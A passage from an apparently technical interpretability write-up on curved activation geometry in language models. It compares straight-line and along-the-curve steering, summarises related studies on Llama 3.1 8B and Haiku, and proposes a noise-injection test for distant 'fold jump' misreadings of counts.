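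The evidence is clearest for Qwen and weaker for OLMo and Llama, whose wrong answers concentrate on a few numbers. The probe also works only within the range of counts used to train it. A search for fold jumps should still record both the internal count and the answer, because a cluster that appears only in the answers needs a different explanation.

### Moving activations by hand

Researchers can also create distant misreadings by changing the activations. A common method moves an activation in a straight line from the average for one value towards the average for another. If the averages lie on a curve, the line leaves the curve. On the toy loop with three harmonics, a straight path from 25 to 100 characters never comes close to the point for 62. The nearest point on the curve is always one of the path's two ends, so an ML decoder returns 25 until halfway and then switches to 100.

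*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers gave the model simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the possible answers. They then moved activations from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the predicted answer passed through the values in between, but along the straight line, probability jumped between non-neighbouring values, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single valid answer.

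They also measured how far the predictions strayed from those the model makes without intervention, accumulated over each path:

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path has a built-in advantage because it passes through averages of normal activations. Still, the comparison shows that an abrupt change during straight-line steering doesn't necessarily mean the model makes such jumps without steering. Natural noise may rarely move activations into the region the line crosses.

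In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model represents bell-shaped distributions with different means along a curve. Moving in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 makes the predicted distribution much too wide near 500, while following the curve preserves the distribution's shape. *Curveball Steering* (2026) finds that its curved method helps most where the activations lie on a strongly curved surface.

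Gurnee and colleagues swapped average activations in Haiku's six-dimensional subspace, which avoids the straight-line problem. Each activation lands near the curve at the new count and keeps its original deviation from the average. They made the swaps in three early layers for the last two tokens, setting the earlier token's count 6 characters lower to keep the two consistent. The resulting change in the line-break prediction is good evidence that the model uses the curve, but it is little evidence about jumps because the swap adds no noise.

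### Adding noise on purpose

In a direct test, researchers would first measure the curve and the natural scatter around it, and use them to predict which distant counts noise could reach most easily. They would then add noise to the count subspace in small steps and record every reading. If the curve has close folds, the error distribution should develop separate peaks at the predicted counts. These peaks should grow steeply with the noise, following $Q(\Delta/2\sigma)$, and the total error should show a threshold. If no folds are within reach, the main peak should only widen.

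The test would separate the two explanations of Haiku's probe error. Suppose that in the case with jumps, every count has one neighbour 53 characters below it and another 53 above. A total jump rate of 0.5% then means that these folds are about $5.6\sigma$ apart. Multiplying the total noise by the factors below would give:

| Total noise relative to natural scatter | Error with local spread only | Error with jumps | Share of readings that jump |
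|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.5% |
| 1.25 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 10.0 | 22.2 | 16% |

Increasing the standard deviation of the total noise by 50% would be enough to make one error almost twice as large as the other. Because variances add, the added noise would need a standard deviation 1.12 times that of the natural scatter.

The added noise should have the same shape as the natural scatter, which can be stronger in some directions than in others. Noise of the same size in unrelated directions would be a control, since it could damage the model without affecting the count. The decoder should pick the nearest point on the curve, because averaging two folds would blur the peaks. It should read only the count subspace, so that a steadily rising direction elsewhere cannot reveal the fold. Later heads might correct the count, so researchers should measure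 it right after adding the noise and again near the output.

Gurnee and colleagues report no such test, and nobody appears to have published one for a language model's count curve. The closest results are for addition, where more addends bring more noise. Wen and colleagues' formula predicts that the average error rate rises roughly in proportion to that noise, from 4% to 10% to 20%. With a folded curve, the rate of large errors would stay near zero at first and then rise suddenly.
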